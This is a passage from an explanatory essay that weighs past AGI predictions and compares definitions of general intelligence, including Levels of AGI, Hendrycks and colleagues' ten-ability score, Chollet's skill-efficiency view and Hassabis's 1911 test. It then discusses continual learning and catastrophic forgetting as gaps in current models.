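| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Still open, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees in November |
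| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, October 2024 | AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026 | Plausible for parts of mathematics, but not for most fields |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Partly right, since many programmers came to depend on AI, but GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of freelance projects acceptably |
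| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | Open until 2030 at the earliest |

These are well-known predictions, not a random sample, so they can't show which side forecasts better overall. In this group, the critics' clearest mistake was claiming that AI would never learn a specific task, while the optimists mainly misjudged how soon broad ability would arrive.

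LeCun's example also shows why even a failed prediction can be hard to interpret. Once the table question was famous, later models could have been trained on text that included it, so answering it correctly was only weak evidence of physical understanding. Correct answers to many new questions of the same kind would be much stronger evidence.

Optimists often hedge their forecasts with words like "plausible" and "as early as", which makes the forecasts hard to refute. A probability is more useful. In November, Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). A single outcome won't prove that estimate right or wrong, but people can compare it with Legg's other forecasts and those of his rivals.

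### What would count as general intelligence

A forecast about AGI can't be checked unless the forecaster defines AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). To count as "competent", a general system must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. No system had reached this level in 2023. The framework is useful for describing partial progress, but evaluators have to choose the tasks, and their choice can determine the result.

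In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They choose ten abilities in advance, based on a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and score each out of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
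| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The definition also leaves out physical skills and economic value by design, so a high total wouldn't show that a system could do most jobs.

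*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits this approach with specifying the abilities beforehand, so nobody can declare success by picking out a system's strengths. But the approach covers many subjects without requiring a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. The definition also doesn't make clear whether a system passes if it can do a task only when a person prompts it.

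Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten abilities equally and to testing each system only once. A system that could not store new memories, and so forgot each day's lessons by the next, could still score 90 out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. If evaluators multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, a single zero would make the total zero, so GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 0. The average is useful for tracking progress, but someone who thinks every ability is essential would prefer the stricter rule.

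Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, which doesn't require a list of abilities. GPT-6 Astra does well by this standard on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but only if its pretraining doesn't count as experience.

Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis expects AGI, with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years.

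The 1911 test would largely solve the contamination problem, provided that the training data contained no later text. But failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models use, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Almost every person would fail too, so the test would measure exceptional scientific creativity rather than ordinary human intelligence.

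Legg's "minimal AGI" requires a system to do the mental tasks that people can typically do. Of these definitions, it is the closest to the everyday idea of a person's general ability. However, a system that is superhuman at mathematics could fail to meet it because it has weak vision or cannot learn on the job.

| Standard | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Competent level in "Levels of AGI" | Arguable, because models do well on many office tasks but poorly on whole freelance projects |
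| All ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Not shown, with long-term memory the clearest gap in 2025 |
| Efficient learning of new tasks | Shown for ARC-AGI-3 games if pretraining doesn't count, but not for work in general |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | No system is known to have passed |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not yet, going by Legg's own forecast |

People can therefore accept every result from 2026 and still disagree about whether scaling leads to general intelligence. Someone who requires only strong performance on most written tasks may think AGI is here or very close. Others require a system to learn a job over months, as an employee does, and there is much less evidence about that.

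### What continual learning would add

Continual learning means that a system keeps gaining skills and knowledge after its developers release it. Sutskever argues that even a person isn't an AGI if the term means knowing how to do everything, because people start most jobs knowing little and learn as they go. He imagines a superintelligent system as something like a very able 15-year-old who could become a programmer or a doctor after some practice.

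The weights of most commercial models stay fixed while customers use them, so new lessons have to go into the input text or saved notes. Some products do update their weights. Javed mentions Cursor's code completion tool, which collects data from many users and trains on it in one batch. That works for lessons many users share, but not for teaching a model the habits of one small company.

Updating a network after every new example tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks researchers can solve it with two changes:

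1. Each weight gets its own learning rate, and the system learns what those rates should be. Most weights then hardly move, so old knowledge survives.
2. The system keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training determines which of them are useful. This replaces the variety that a network has at the start of training and gradually loses.

Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch, rather than apply these methods to an existing one, so that it learned how to learn as well as what to know. If so, scaling today's training methods won't be enough, even if the new method also needs enormous amounts of computation.

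A model may not need to update its weights to learn from experience. Preserving reasoning and summaries brought Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score close to the maximum without any change to its weights. A large enough memory might let a model learn a whole job in the same way. Reynolds is sceptical and describes long inputs and external retrieval as ways to fake persistence. But a user may not care where a system stores a lesson if it applies the lesson correctly months later.

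Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, perfect long-term storage would have raised GPT-5's total by only 10 points, to 67. In a real job it could matter much more, because a system that remembered every correction would make fewer mistakes of every kind. To test this, evaluators could give a model that keeps notes and a new employee the same job for three months, with new tasks each week and the same feedback, and measure how much each improves. They would then repeat the test with a copy of the model that loses its notes every night. If the model with notes kept pace with the employee, it wouldn't need to change its weights to learn that job. If it improved at first and then stalled while the employee kept getting better, the case for a new learning method would be much stronger.
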